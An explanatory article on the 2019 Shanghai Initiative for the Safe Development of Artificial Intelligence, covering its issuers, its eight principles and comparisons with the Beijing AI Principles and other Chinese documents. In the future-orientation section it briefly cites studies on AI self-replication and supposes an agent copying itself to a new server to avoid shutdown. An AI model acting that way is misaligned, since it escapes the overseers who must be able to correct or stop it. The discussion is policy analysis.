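# The 2019 Shanghai Initiative for the Safe Development of Artificial Intelligence

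## Who issued the initiative, and when

The Shanghai Initiative for the Safe Development of Artificial Intelligence (人工智能安全发展上海倡议) is a Chinese statement of eight principles for safe AI, on matters such as privacy, responsibility for harm, fair algorithms and military use. A committee of experts in Shanghai issued it on 2 July 2019, the same afternoon that the city founded the committee. Scientists and people from the AI industry had released an earlier text with the same Chinese name on 18 September 2018, during the city's first World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Neither text was legally binding.

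The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly event in Shanghai that combines speeches and specialist forums with a large trade exhibition. Central government departments, two national scientific bodies and the Shanghai city government host it together. The first conference opened on 17 September 2018 with a congratulatory letter from President Xi Jinping, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018). The commission is the city department for industry and information technology, and its notices are the main record of the initiative's 2019 release. The commission's *2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference will be held in Shanghai* (2019) gave the dates of the second conference as 29 to 31 August.

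### The words in the title

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English writing about AI, "safety" mostly means that a system does no accidental harm, and "security" that it withstands attack, theft and misuse. Translators from Chinese therefore have to choose one word or print both. New America's *Translation* (2019) of a draft pledge by a Chinese AI industry alliance renders 安全可控 as "secure/safe and controllable". Chinese institutions have faced the same choice when translating their own documents. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, which the Chinese trade site Secrss (2025) published in both languages, uses both nouns in its English title, while its Chinese title uses *anquan* once.

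This is why the initiative goes by several English names. In September 2018 China Daily called it the "Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development". In July 2019 the city itself called it the "Initiative for Artificial Intelligence Security Development in Shanghai", which a reader could easily take for a local cybersecurity plan. In the Chinese title, "Shanghai" modifies "initiative", so the title describes Shanghai's appeal about AI in general rather than about AI in Shanghai.

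The "initiative" of the title is *changyi* (倡议), a public call in which the issuer proposes a course of action and asks others to join in. It is not legally binding. The word can be a noun or a verb, and *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses it as a noun in the title and as a verb in the phrase 我们倡议 ("we call for"), which introduces the proposals. The ministry's official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates the noun in the title as "Initiative".

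That example comes from a national government, but other bodies issue such calls too. Jiang (2026) reported in China Daily that 16 Chinese scientific and technological associations introduced an AI governance initiative in April 2026. The word "initiative" alone therefore does not show whether the state, a profession or a company issued a text, and the Shanghai document's issuer takes some work to identify.

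### The committee and the city

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee issued the initiative in 2019. Nearly everything known about the committee comes from one notice, *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019), which the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization posted on the afternoon of the founding meeting.

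According to the notice, the city set up the committee "on the basis of" an older body, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Expert Committee. The older committee was already meeting in January 2019, as the commission reported in *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019). Its director was Xu Kuangdi, a former vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body, and its deputy director was Pan Yunhe, formerly second in command at the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

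The relationship between the two committees is less clear than "on the basis of" suggests. The director of the new security committee was He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He Jifeng joined the older committee only on 28 August 2019, eight weeks after taking charge of the new one, so the security committee cannot have been simply a working group of the older committee's existing members. The city's party secretary, Li Qiang, appointed him and other additional members at a meeting that the commission described in *Experts gave advice on accelerating the construction of artificial intelligence highlands* (2019).

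Its deputy director was Jiang Changjun, whom the city listed as president of Donghua University in Shanghai. The other members came from universities, research institutes and companies. The commission did not name them in the notice, so it is unclear how many there were and which companies were represented. This matters because a company that helps write principles for its own industry has an interest in the outcome.

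A secretariat at the Shanghai Cyber Network Security Industry Innovation Research Institute handled the day-to-day work. The choice of host suggests that the organisers were thinking at least as much about protecting networks and data from attackers as about accidents caused by AI itself.

Chen Mingbo, deputy secretary-general of the city government, set out the committee's tasks in a speech at the meeting: medium- and long-term planning, the evaluation of major projects, security practice in important fields of application, and research on frontier topics. The experts then exchanged suggestions on legal support, safeguards, the regulation of key areas, technical research and international cooperation. This work is all advisory, and the notice gives the committee no power to inspect companies, license products or punish anyone.

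The guest list shows how closely the city was involved. Chen gave the speech, and Wu Jincheng, the head of the Commission of Economy and Informatization, chaired the meeting. Shi Weidong, vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society, attended, as did officials from the city's development and science commissions. The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that oversees internet policy nationally, also sent people. The city government convened the event and published the resulting text, but none of this amounts to adopting it as policy.

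Press coverage obscured this distinction. *Shanghai moves to beef up online security*, an article on the English-language news site Shine, called the text a "government initiative". The English word "initiative" may have contributed to this, since it can mean an official programme or a public appeal. But the city also encouraged people to read the text as the government's. In its notice, the commission called the document both the committee's first initiative and "the declaration issued by Shanghai to the whole country and the world".

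The initiative is probably best described as a text that experts issued in their own name, with the city's sponsorship and approval. The headline of the notice names the committee as the issuer, and there is no sign of a municipal decree. The committee was formed only on the afternoon of 2 July, so it can hardly have debated and written eight principles as a body before the meeting ended. Somebody must have drafted the text beforehand. It could have been officials, the future members, or the people behind the 2018 version, but the notice does not indicate which.

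On 2 July, the day the initiative was launched, Wu Jincheng also helped to unveil the Shanghai AI Development Alliance, an industry body with 55 organisations on its council and more than a hundred ordinary members, according to *上海人工智能发展联盟揭牌成立* by Shanghai SASAC, the city agency that supervises state-owned companies. At that ceremony the city announced 28 places and uses for which it wanted AI products, and tied them to the coming WAIC. They included smart buildings and smart driving around the Expo site in Pudong, and officials planned to collect proposals from AI companies worldwide, according to the Pudong New Area government's *Shanghai to expand AI applications* (2019). The department that chaired the launch of the safety principles was therefore also promoting the industry. The city presented safety and industry promotion as compatible, with Chen describing the committee's job as finding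 a "more inclusive and open" path of secure development for Shanghai.

There is little record of the committee afterwards. *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022), the commission's report on the older strategic committee, lists He Jifeng and Jiang Changjun as members of that committee but does not mention a security committee or their posts on it. The security committee may have continued working quietly, merged back into the parent body or lapsed.

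### Two releases

Two newspapers reported the earlier text in 2018, and both give the date as 18 September. In *Security paramount in AI field*, published in China Daily that day, He Wei (2018) wrote that "industry experts and academicians" had made a pledge on Tuesday, following an initiative that its backers unveiled on the sidelines of WAIC. Two days later, the Shanghai paper Wenhui Daily ran a longer account, Shen Zhushi's *憧憬人工智能的未来 不能忽视硬币的另一面* (2018) ("Dreaming of AI's future, we cannot ignore the other side of the coin"). Shen wrote that the text was released "the day before yesterday" at a WAIC forum on intelligent security and the protection of humanity's future, and gave it exactly the same Chinese title as the 2019 document.

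Shen also described the concerns raised at the forum. Speakers worried that AI could piece together a person's character from scattered data and undo the anonymisation meant to protect people, and they cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had harvested American Facebook users' data. They discussed how hard it is to supervise algorithms that even their programmers cannot explain, and asked whether the owner or the software developer should pay when an autonomous machine causes damage. According to Shen's paraphrase of the initiative, its backers could see some of the dangers, but working out how to deal with them would take continued thought and effort.

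Neither 2018 report mentions a committee. Shen attributed the text only to people in the field. The city's 2019 notice did not mention 2018. Its only claim of priority was that the Initiative was "the first initiative document issued after the establishment of the Security Committee", which is true even if the text was written earlier.

The new committee most likely reissued the 2018 initiative in 2019, perhaps after some editing. No known source compares the two wordings, so this conclusion rests on second-hand accounts, which overlap a good deal. The two texts have the same title, and five of the eight headings in the commission's notice match points in He Wei's 2018 report: orientation to the future, clear responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use. The commission also described the 2019 text as aimed at "protecting the future of human beings", which is close to the theme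 of the forum where the 2018 text came out.

The "perhaps" is warranted because the text could have been revised. The commission wrote that the 2019 text drew on the consensus about AI security in China and abroad, and other Chinese bodies had published AI principles in the weeks before. Shine's summary from July 2019 includes a call for worldwide standards to avoid the risks of incompatible technologies and policies. He Wei's summary has nothing so specific, although a Tencent manager quoted in the same article asked for countries to coordinate on technical standards. The difference may come from the drafters, or only from what each reporter chose to include.

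The most striking demand connected with the initiative comes from He Wei's 2018 report, which said the initiative asked for risk assessment and security oversight of "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines". Self-improvement here means an AI system making itself more capable, and self-replication means one making working copies of itself. Neither the commission's notice nor Shine's article repeats the demand in 2019. If the committee reissued the 2018 text unchanged, the 2019 version contained the demand too, but this is a reasonable inference that remains unconfirmed.

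The committee issued the initiative eight weeks before the 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened, although some descriptions tie it to that conference. No known report describes anyone presenting it again there. The commission's account of the strategic committee's meeting on 28 August, the day before the opening, does not mention the initiative, even though He Jifeng joined the strategic committee at that meeting. A speaker at one of the forums could still have brought it up.

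The mistake could easily have arisen because the 2018 text came out at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) only a year earlier. A different document on AI security, the *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)*, also appeared at the 2019 conference, and a Chinese news site published it on 30 August. The guidelines proposed legal measures against dangers ranging from bugs and hackers to algorithmic bias and unemployment, and had no named authors. Wenhui Daily also reported another "Shanghai initiative" from the 2018 conference, which participants in a seminar on AI and the rule of law released on 19 September, one day after the security text.

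It is therefore safest to cite the document with two dates, 18 September 2018 for the first text under this title and 2 July 2019 for the committee's release. No evidence supports dating it to August 2019.

### The call for cases and papers

At the July meeting, He Jifeng also announced a worldwide call for "practice cases" and papers on innovation in AI industry security. A practice case here is an account of how an organisation has handled a security problem in real use. Companies, universities, research institutes and international organisations could submit entries, and the organisers promised to announce the results at WAIC 2019 in August.

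The call for cases complemented the initiative's eight general principles, because the cases could have shown what some developers were already doing to meet them. The organisers had eight weeks to advertise the call, receive entries from around the world and judge them. That left little time for new research, so they were probably counting on existing work.

It is unclear whether they got it. There is no known list of selected cases or papers, and no known report of an announcement at the conference. The organisers may have named their choices at a minor session that the press didn't cover, or the call may have produced too little to announce.

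## The eight principles and what they ask for

In its July 2019 notice, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization listed the initiative's eight headings: orientation to the future, putting people first, clear responsibility, privacy, fairness in algorithms, transparent oversight, peaceful use and open cooperation. The text under those headings is only partly known, because no full copy of either version has been found in Chinese or English. The Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles platform, an online collection associated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, may have a copy. According to *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), the platform's users can search many sets of AI principles by keyword and find passages with similar meanings.

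Newspaper summaries describe some of the content of six of the eight principles. The other two, people-centredness and transparent oversight, are known by name only. The summaries are journalists' English paraphrases of a Chinese text, so their exact wording is weak evidence of what the original says.

| Principle | Reported in 2018 | Reported in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Future orientation | Risk assessment and oversight of processes such as self-improvement and self-replication | Name only |
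| People-centredness | Nothing | Name only |
| Clear responsibility | A mechanism for establishing and sharing responsibility in each kind of use | Name only |
| Privacy protection | AI must not undermine privacy or data security | AI must not develop at the expense of privacy; stronger data protection law |
| Fair algorithms | Name only | Clear "motives" and interpretability, to avoid unfair effects |
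| Transparent oversight | Nothing | Name only |
| Peaceful use | Prevention of military abuse that threatens world peace | Prudence in military use |
| Open cooperation | Nothing | Worldwide standards |

### Future orientation

This principle makes the most unusual demand of the eight, for risk assessment and oversight of self-improvement and self-replication. The only source for that demand is He Wei's 2018 report. He Wei wrote that the text also told AI practitioners to keep the technology oriented to the future. People normally assess risk before a process starts, by working out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Oversight continues while the process runs, and it is of little use unless the overseer can stop the process. He Wei mentioned no ban and no point at which a developer should halt.

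The initiative is milder on self-replication than many later statements. It would allow a developer to build a self-copying system as long as somebody assessed and monitored it. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) notes that international statements on AI safety now commonly treat self-replication as a "red line" that no system should cross.

Shen's Wenhui Daily article on the 2018 release offers a possible reason for the mildness. Shen described "conservatives" who regard human control of AI as a boundary that technology must never cross. But Shen added that any country that slows its research takes a serious risk, because AI can quickly widen the gap in power between states. Assessment and oversight would let the research continue. It is not known whether the drafters reasoned this way.

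Few sets of principles covered such long-term questions in 2018. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* found that most of those it surveyed did not consider artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across many kinds of task, or the superintelligence that might follow it. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which a Beijing research institute released in May 2019, did cover long-term planning. Even so, a Chinese white paper from October 2019 described AI as still in its infancy, with specialised systems that lacked autonomy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version titled *AI Security Standardization White Paper (2019)*.

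The Shanghai clause, as He Wei reported it, refers to two processes. An inspector could look for either without first deciding how intelligent a machine is, and the clause does not depend on predictions about general intelligence.

Researchers have since tested self-replication directly. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that existing AI systems could already copy themselves, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) announced a similar result in its title. Leading AI companies had looked for the ability during 2024 and not found it. The results may differ because of the choice of models or the tools the testers supplied. Either way, the outcome of a risk assessment can depend a good deal on who carries it out.

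The clause would also need to define replication. A data centre that starts extra copies of a chatbot when traffic rises is multiplying a machine, but under a rule that engineers wrote and can switch off. That differs from an agent copying itself to a new server to avoid a shutdown. He Wei's summary covers both cases or neither, depending on how one reads "self".

Self-improvement is even harder to define. Suppose an AI company gives its own AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) research tasks such as monitoring training runs and writing the code that serves models to users, and the agents complete about half of them unaided.

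On a strict reading, the clause does not cover this, because self-improvement would mean a system making itself more capable, whereas these agents do separate pieces of work for human researchers. On a broader reading it does, because their work contributes to more capable models, which can then power the next agents.

The broader reading seems better. The main worry about self-improvement is that abilities could grow faster than people can check them, which applies equally to a system that helps build its own replacement. He Wei's phrase "critical processes like" also suggests that the two processes were only examples.

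Still, the share of tasks completed would be a poor basis for the assessment itself. An assessor would want to know how much of the agents' work changed the abilities of the next model and how closely people checked that work before using it, and the share of tasks completed measures neither. For example, an agent can watch a training run for faults without designing the training, and better serving code may make a model cheaper to run without making it more capable.

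It is also unclear who would do the assessment. He Wei mentioned only "AI practitioners", which would leave the company to assess itself. The company has the necessary access and expertise, but also a commercial interest in continuing. The Shanghai committee was supposed to evaluate major projects, but it could only advise. A national regulator could do the job if a government gave it the power, but the reported wording includes no call for this.

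### People-centredness

The heading "people-oriented" probably translates 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*, "putting people first"), a stock phrase in Chinese policy. No report describes what the initiative asks for under this heading, or of whom. The idea was conventional. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* observed that proposals at the time mainly concerned beneficial, human-centred design. It criticised this focus as too narrow and argued for principles that also treated future AI as a "cognitive living system".

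People-centredness is closest to the principle of future orientation, since both concern the protection of human beings. People-centredness is about whose interests AI should serve, both now and later, while future orientation is about dangers that may arise as the technology advances.

Putting people first is too general a heading to settle much, since both camps in Shen's account could fairly claim to do it. The conservatives wanted to slow the spread of AI in labour-intensive industries to limit unemployment while new kinds of jobs appeared. The progressives thought it futile to resist job losses and preferred to share the new wealth so that every citizen had enough income for a decent life.

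### Clear responsibility

According to He Wei, the 2018 text called for a mechanism to establish and share responsibility for AI security. The mechanism would vary by type of use and draw on both law and ethical norms. Legislators and courts would have to supply the law, so this principle extends well beyond the AI practitioners He Wei mentioned at the start. Oversight under the future orientation principle is meant to prevent harm, whereas a rule on responsibility mostly determines who answers for harm that has already happened.

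Wenhui Daily printed a test case alongside the news of the initiative, in which an autonomous machine damages another person's property. The owner seems to be the one who should pay, but can reply that the software developer is at fault because an algorithm controlled the machine. This example and the two below under privacy and transparency are the newspaper's, and may not have appeared in the initiative.

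The word "sharing" in the principle implies that liability need not fall entirely on one side, and a separate rule for each kind of use would let lawmakers treat a delivery robot differently from a surgical one. But the reported wording does not specify how to divide the cost or who must prove what. After an accident, an owner and a developer who had read it would still disagree, and a court would have to apply existing law.

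Real disputes would often involve more than two parties. The October 2019 white paper divided the AI supply chain into makers of chips and other infrastructure, data providers, technology service vendors, product makers, and firms that assemble solutions for particular industries. Any of them might have contributed to the fault. The question of legal liability was still open eight weeks after the committee's release, when the guidelines from the 2019 Shanghai conference, translated by CSET as *AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines*, listed it among the year's five priorities.

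### Privacy protection

Privacy is one of two principles whose content was reported in both 2018 and 2019. In He Wei's 2018 summary, AI must not undermine "user privacy and data security and technology roadmaps". The mention of roadmaps is odd, since they don't seem to need protection from AI. It may be a mistranslation of Chinese text that asked developers to choose technical approaches that protect privacy. In 2019 Shine reported that AI must not develop at the expense of users' privacy, which is a demand on developers, and that legislators should therefore strengthen laws on data protection in AI applications.

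Shen's example for privacy was the inference of personal traits from seemingly unrelated data. According to Shen, Cambridge Analytica's information on Americans included sexual orientation, intelligence, religion, political views and drug use.

Taken literally, the principle covers this case, because the person loses privacy whatever method the company used. Writing a law to enforce it would be harder, because many privacy rules rely on consent when a company collects data. A user might have agreed to the collection of every fragment without ever disclosing the trait that the company later inferred. A stronger law would have to regulate inference as well as collection, and neither newspaper's summary mentions inference.

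Shen also asked whether internet giants might use private data for 杀熟 (*sha shu*), the practice of exploiting regular customers, typically by charging them more than new ones. This practice concerns both privacy, because of what the company knows about the customer, and the neighbouring principle of fair algorithms, because of the higher price. A company could break either principle alone. For instance, compiling an intimate profile that it never uses would break only the privacy principle.

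### Fair algorithms and transparent oversight

He Wei's 2018 article mentioned algorithm fairness only as a topic, so the content of this principle comes from 2019. Shine wrote that algorithms need "clear motives and interpretability", so that neither they nor their data lead to unfair treatment. "Motives" probably refers to the purposes that developers set for an algorithm. Interpretability means that people can understand why a system produced a given result. The requirement applies to whoever designs the algorithm or chooses its data.

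A program can be unfair because of its data or its purpose. Suppose a bank trains a program on its past lending decisions. If its staff used to turn down applicants from certain districts without good reason, the program will probably learn to do the same, however carefully the engineers wrote the code. Even with good data, the bank could set a purpose that harms some customers, such as finding those who will accept the worst terms.

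Checking for such effects can conflict with privacy. An auditor needs to know each applicant's ethnic group to find out whether the program treats the groups alike, but a strict privacy rule might stop the bank from holding that information. No report indicates that the initiative ranked its principles or explained how to choose between them.

Fairness concerns how an algorithm treats people, while transparent oversight presumably concerns whether anyone outside the company can check it. An algorithm can satisfy either principle without the other. Interpretability would serve both. Shine tied it to fairness, but the article was a short summary and could easily have merged two clauses.

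"Transparent supervision", the name in the city's notice, is ambiguous as well. It could mean that developers must open their systems to supervisors, or that supervisors must work in public. In June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019), a body under China's science ministry, wrote that AI systems should become more transparent and explainable, and should gradually become open to audit, supervision and tracing. The Shanghai drafters may have meant something similar, which would support the first reading, but the only evidence is the shared vocabulary.

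Wenhui Daily's third problem, the algorithmic "black box", is a good test of that meaning. Shen gave three causes:

1. A company treats its algorithm as a trade secret or private property and refuses to disclose it.
2. The company publishes the source code, but ordinary people lack the technical skill to follow it.
3. The algorithm is so complex that even its programmers cannot explain a particular decision.

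Trade secrets conflict with transparency most directly. Regulators need some disclosure to supervise a company, but a company that discloses everything may lose its product to a competitor. Confidential inspection, in which a regulator examines the algorithm and publishes its findings, is a reasonable compromise. It works only if the regulator can compel companies to cooperate, which the Shanghai committee could not do.

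Disclosure alone does not help with the second problem. People also need an explanation in ordinary language, or an expert they trust to read the code for them. Shen illustrated the general difficulty with the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people on the majority vote of three predictors and keep any dissenting prediction secret. The example is closer to the first cause than to the third, since the dissenting report exists and the authorities hide it.

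The third cause is the hardest, because nobody has an explanation to disclose. Some researchers already thought the problem was exaggerated. On the day of the 2018 release, Xu Lei, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told another conference forum that "black box" no longer really suited deep neural networks, the layered systems behind most modern AI. He said research in at least three or four directions had explained something of how they learn, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2018) reported in the Xinmin Evening News. Feng Jianfeng of Fudan University was less confident, and said in the same newspaper that data-driven models predict well by a process that is difficult to understand. Xu Lei's point is fair, but a better general theory of learning does not explain why a bank's program rejected a particular loan applicant.

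Law can partly address this problem. According to the October 2019 white paper's summary, the European Union's data protection regulation requires some explicability and restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Where it permits such a decision under a contract, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their own view and reject the outcome. They can therefore challenge a decision that no one can explain, although the system itself remains a black box. It is unknown whether the Shanghai initiative asked for anything similar.

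### Peaceful use

He Wei's 2018 report called for efforts to prevent the abuse of AI in military fields from threatening global peace and stability. In Shine's 2019 version, military use must be prudent. Both are weaker than the heading, "Peaceful use", which read literally would rule out military AI altogether. "Abuse" implies that some military use is acceptable, and a requirement to be prudent presupposes that military use takes place.

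The two reports also differ. The 2018 wording concerns global consequences, so a small and contained use of an AI weapon might fall outside it. A requirement of prudence would apply to every military use, but it is vaguer, and armed forces would presumably judge their own compliance.

Neither version mentions autonomous weapons or human control over the decision to fire, though a soldier or an engineer would need to know about both. The principle also depends on governments and armies more than any other on the list, but He Wei's article addressed practitioners. An engineer could follow it by refusing certain work, though there was less of that work at the time. The October 2019 white paper counted military applications among those still in relative infancy.

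### Open cooperation

The only reported content of this principle is a call, in Shine's 2019 article, for worldwide standards to prevent risks from incompatibility. For example, two countries might require different emergency signals from driverless lorries, and a lorry that crossed the border could then misread a warning. Standards bodies and governments would have to do most of the work on such standards. This principle complements the one on peaceful use because it concerns dangers that arise between countries without hostile intent.

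He Wei's 2018 article quotes Irakli Beridze, who headed the United Nations centre for AI and robotics. Beridze saw President Xi's letter to the conference as a sign that China was encouraging the sharing of critical AI findings and welcomed cooperation against misuse. He was commenting on the letter, not the initiative, but his remark suggests how people at the conference understood openness.

Openness of that kind can work against the other principles. A laboratory that publishes a method for AI systems to improve themselves is cooperating openly, but it also gives the method to armies and to groups that will not assess the risks. Standards are easier to share than discoveries, because a common test for self-replication could help every developer detect it without teaching anyone how to build a system that does it. The conflict is small if the initiative called for openness only about standards,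 as Shine's summary would allow. If the call extended to research findings, the drafters needed some rule about what to withhold, and no report mentions one.

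## How it compares with the Beijing AI Principles and other Chinese documents of 2019

Between late May and the end of August 2019, Chinese institutions issued four other documents on principles or laws for AI. Three are lists of principles or commitments published in the six weeks before the Shanghai committee's founding meeting. The fourth is a set of legal proposals from that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. All four have complete English texts, which give some idea of what the Shanghai drafters may have meant by headings of which only the names survive.

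### The four documents

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May. The academy is a research institute backed by the science ministry and the Beijing city government, according to *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) dates the release to 28 May, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) reported it on 26 May. Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and universities, national research institutes and an industry alliance endorsed the principles.

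China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a draft of its Joint Pledge on 31 May and invited comments until 30 June. Institutions led by a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had launched the alliance in 2017, and New America described it as apparently "pseudo-official". It had more than 250 ordinary members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The draft has 18 articles and is the only one of these documents in the first person. The companies, universities and institutes that sign it make commitments about their own behaviour.

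The National Governance Principles followed on 17 June. The Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee that issued them in March, led by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. New America listed seven members, including Zeng from the Beijing project and one person each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. The committee addressed its eight principles to everyone involved in developing AI.

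The unsigned conference guidelines came last, on 30 August. CSET's translation ends with the names of two conference forums, one on AI security and one on the rule of law. The guidelines cover algorithms, data, intellectual property, employment and legal liability. For each topic, they list risks and propose legal responses, mostly for lawmakers and regulators to carry out.

These guidelines may be a successor to the 2018 initiative. Shen's account of the forum that produced the 2018 text also uses 高端对话 ("high-level dialogue"), the Chinese label for the 2019 security forum. The other Shanghai initiative of 2018 came from a seminar on AI and law, which would match the second forum. No direct evidence shows that the same people organised the events in both years.

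The entries for Shanghai in this table come from the newspaper reports of 2018 and 2019. A dash means that the wording is unknown.

| | Shanghai initiative | Beijing AI Principles | Joint Pledge (draft) | National Governance Principles | Conference guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Experts at a conference forum (2018); city expert committee (2019) | Research academy | Industry alliance | Science ministry's expert committee | Two conference forums |
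| Addressees | AI practitioners | Developers, users and those who govern AI | Signatory companies, universities and institutes | Everyone involved in developing AI | Mainly lawmakers and regulators |
| Long-term risk | Assessment and oversight of self-improvement and self-replication | Research on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Research on potential risks | Research and foresight on increasingly advanced AI | Mentions future "self-awareness"; proposes no separate measure |
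| Privacy | No development at the expense of privacy; stronger law | Respect for privacy; informed consent; ways to withdraw data | Lawful and necessary collection; extra protection for minors | Right to know and choose; ways to withdraw consent | Stricter law and enforcement |
| Fairness | Clear purposes and interpretable algorithms | Systems as fair as possible | Continual testing for discrimination | Removal of bias at every stage | Ethical norms in design; explainable systems |
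| Responsibility | Mechanism to establish and share it in each kind of use | Developers weigh and reduce risks | Prompt identification of the responsible party; insurance | Accountability mechanism | Liability by degree of fault; insurance |
| Military use | Prevention of abuse that threatens peace; prudence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| International cooperation | Worldwide standards | Cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Cross-border exchange; work on standards | International framework that respects national practices | Not mentioned |
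| Means of enforcement | — | None; more detailed guidelines to follow | Self-discipline, ethical reviews, public supervision | None | Proposes laws; has no force itself |

Peaceful use is the only Shanghai heading with no counterpart in any of the other documents. The Beijing principles, the Joint Pledge and the conference guidelines all discuss people who lose their jobs to AI, but no report links the Shanghai initiative to that subject.

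### Clues to the missing wording

The conference guidelines are the best guide to some of the Shanghai initiative's obscure phrases, because they came from the same city and the same series of conferences. For example, He's 2018 summary says that AI must not undermine "technology roadmaps". The guidelines' chapter on data security recommends wider "technology development pathways", meaning methods that learn from smaller data sets instead of vast ones. "Roadmap" and "pathway" could easily be two translations of one Chinese term. If so, the 2018 text was probably a call for developers to favour methods that need less personal data.

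The guidelines also use the phrase "transparent supervision", one of the eight headings in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice. In the guidelines it means that governments regulate AI products by law, while companies set up their own systems for supervising algorithms and cooperate with regulators. This is closer to inspection than to publishing algorithms. The Shanghai heading may well have meant the same, although the guidelines could have borrowed the phrase and given it their own meaning.

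The guidelines set a rule for responsibility, while the reported initiative only asks for a mechanism. Designers, producers, operators and users share liability according to how far each was at fault. Hackers are liable for damage they cause by breaking in. Insurance covers harm from hazards that nobody could have predicted when the product was at an early stage. In the newspaper's example of an autonomous machine that damages someone's property, an owner who misused the machine would pay, and so would a developer who wrote faulty software. A court would still have to decide who must prove fault, which is difficult to prove when the developer cannot explain the algorithm.

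### Long-term risk

The Shanghai Initiative, the Beijing AI Principles and the national committee's document all address AI more advanced than that of 2019, but their recommendations differ. The Shanghai Initiative reportedly calls for risk assessment and oversight of self-improvement and self-replication. The Beijing AI Principles encourage continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and say that people should consider "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. The national committee's document calls for research and foresight about increasingly advanced AI, without naming any kind.

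Suppose a laboratory builds a system that rewrites its own training code. Under the Shanghai clause, someone should assess the risk and monitor the process. Under Beijing's clause on long-term planning, the laboratory could go ahead with no extra step, as long as researchers somewhere were studying such risks. Under another Beijing principle, the laboratory should keep improving the system's reliability and controllability, but that principle applies to every AI system and does not single out self-improvement. Beijing's long-term clause covers more kinds of future AI than Shanghai's but places fewer demands on developers.

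In practice, the Joint Pledge comes closest to Shanghai's demand. Its fifth article commits signatories to evaluate each system's potential risks and ensure that people can supervise it and promptly take over. The reported Shanghai wording has no provision for taking over. A company that kept the pledge would probably do most of what Shanghai asked for, at least while its system stayed on its own computers. If copies ran on other people's machines, the company might be unable to take over all of them.

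The national clause looks like a vaguer version of Beijing's. Both call for continuing research, and both end with the aim that AI always benefit society. Zeng worked on both texts, so the national committee must have known the Beijing terms. The English version posted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences has "higher level of AI" where New America's has "increasingly advanced AI", and neither phrase specifies how advanced a system must be for the clause to apply. The committee may have thought "superintelligence" too speculative for a ministry's document, or its members may have disagreed about the term.

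Shanghai's pairing of self-improvement with self-replication probably came from abroad. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, list the 23 Asilomar AI Principles among the main American statements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, developed them in connection with a 2017 conference. One principle is that AI systems designed to recursively improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The Shanghai drafters are unlikely to have arrived at the same pair independently a year later. If they used the Asilomar text, they softened "strict safety and control measures" to assessment and oversight, though the softer wording could be He's paraphrase.

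### Military use

Only the Shanghai initiative mentions military AI, calling for prudence and the prevention of abuse. The Joint Pledge has an article on avoiding harm to society and the public from the abuse of AI, and the national committee called for an end to "malicious application". The Beijing AI Principles call for avoiding a "malicious AI race", which could include an arms race, but the phrase appears in a principle about cooperation between fields, organisations and regions.

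Applied literally, some of these general clauses would restrict weapons more than Shanghai's does. Under Shanghai's clause, an army could argue that using an armed drone that chooses its own targets is prudent. The same drone would break the Beijing principle that nobody should use AI to harm human beings, and the Joint Pledge too unless a person could promptly take control. But both documents were probably meant for civilian products, since neither contains the exemption for national defence that one would expect if it covered weapons.

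The Shanghai clause is therefore more notable for raising the subject than for what it calls for. The subject was topical in 2018, when the United States, Russia and other countries blocked formal United Nations negotiations on fully autonomous weapons, as Daly and colleagues recount. China's government has since used similar language in *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a submission to the United Nations on military AI in which it asked states to be "prudent and responsible" while they develop legitimate defence capabilities.

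### How far the issuers explain the differences

The Beijing AI Principles recommend research on long-term risk, which is easy for an academy of researchers to recommend because its own members would do the work. A laboratory would welcome oversight of AI self-improvement less, because that oversight could slow its projects down.

The Joint Pledge shows the interests of industry more plainly. Its signatories promise to promote insurance that spreads the risks of AI across society and to "alleviate public concerns". Both aims may help the public, but they also help companies that want predictable costs and willing customers. The alliance reserved the right to interpret and revise the pledge.

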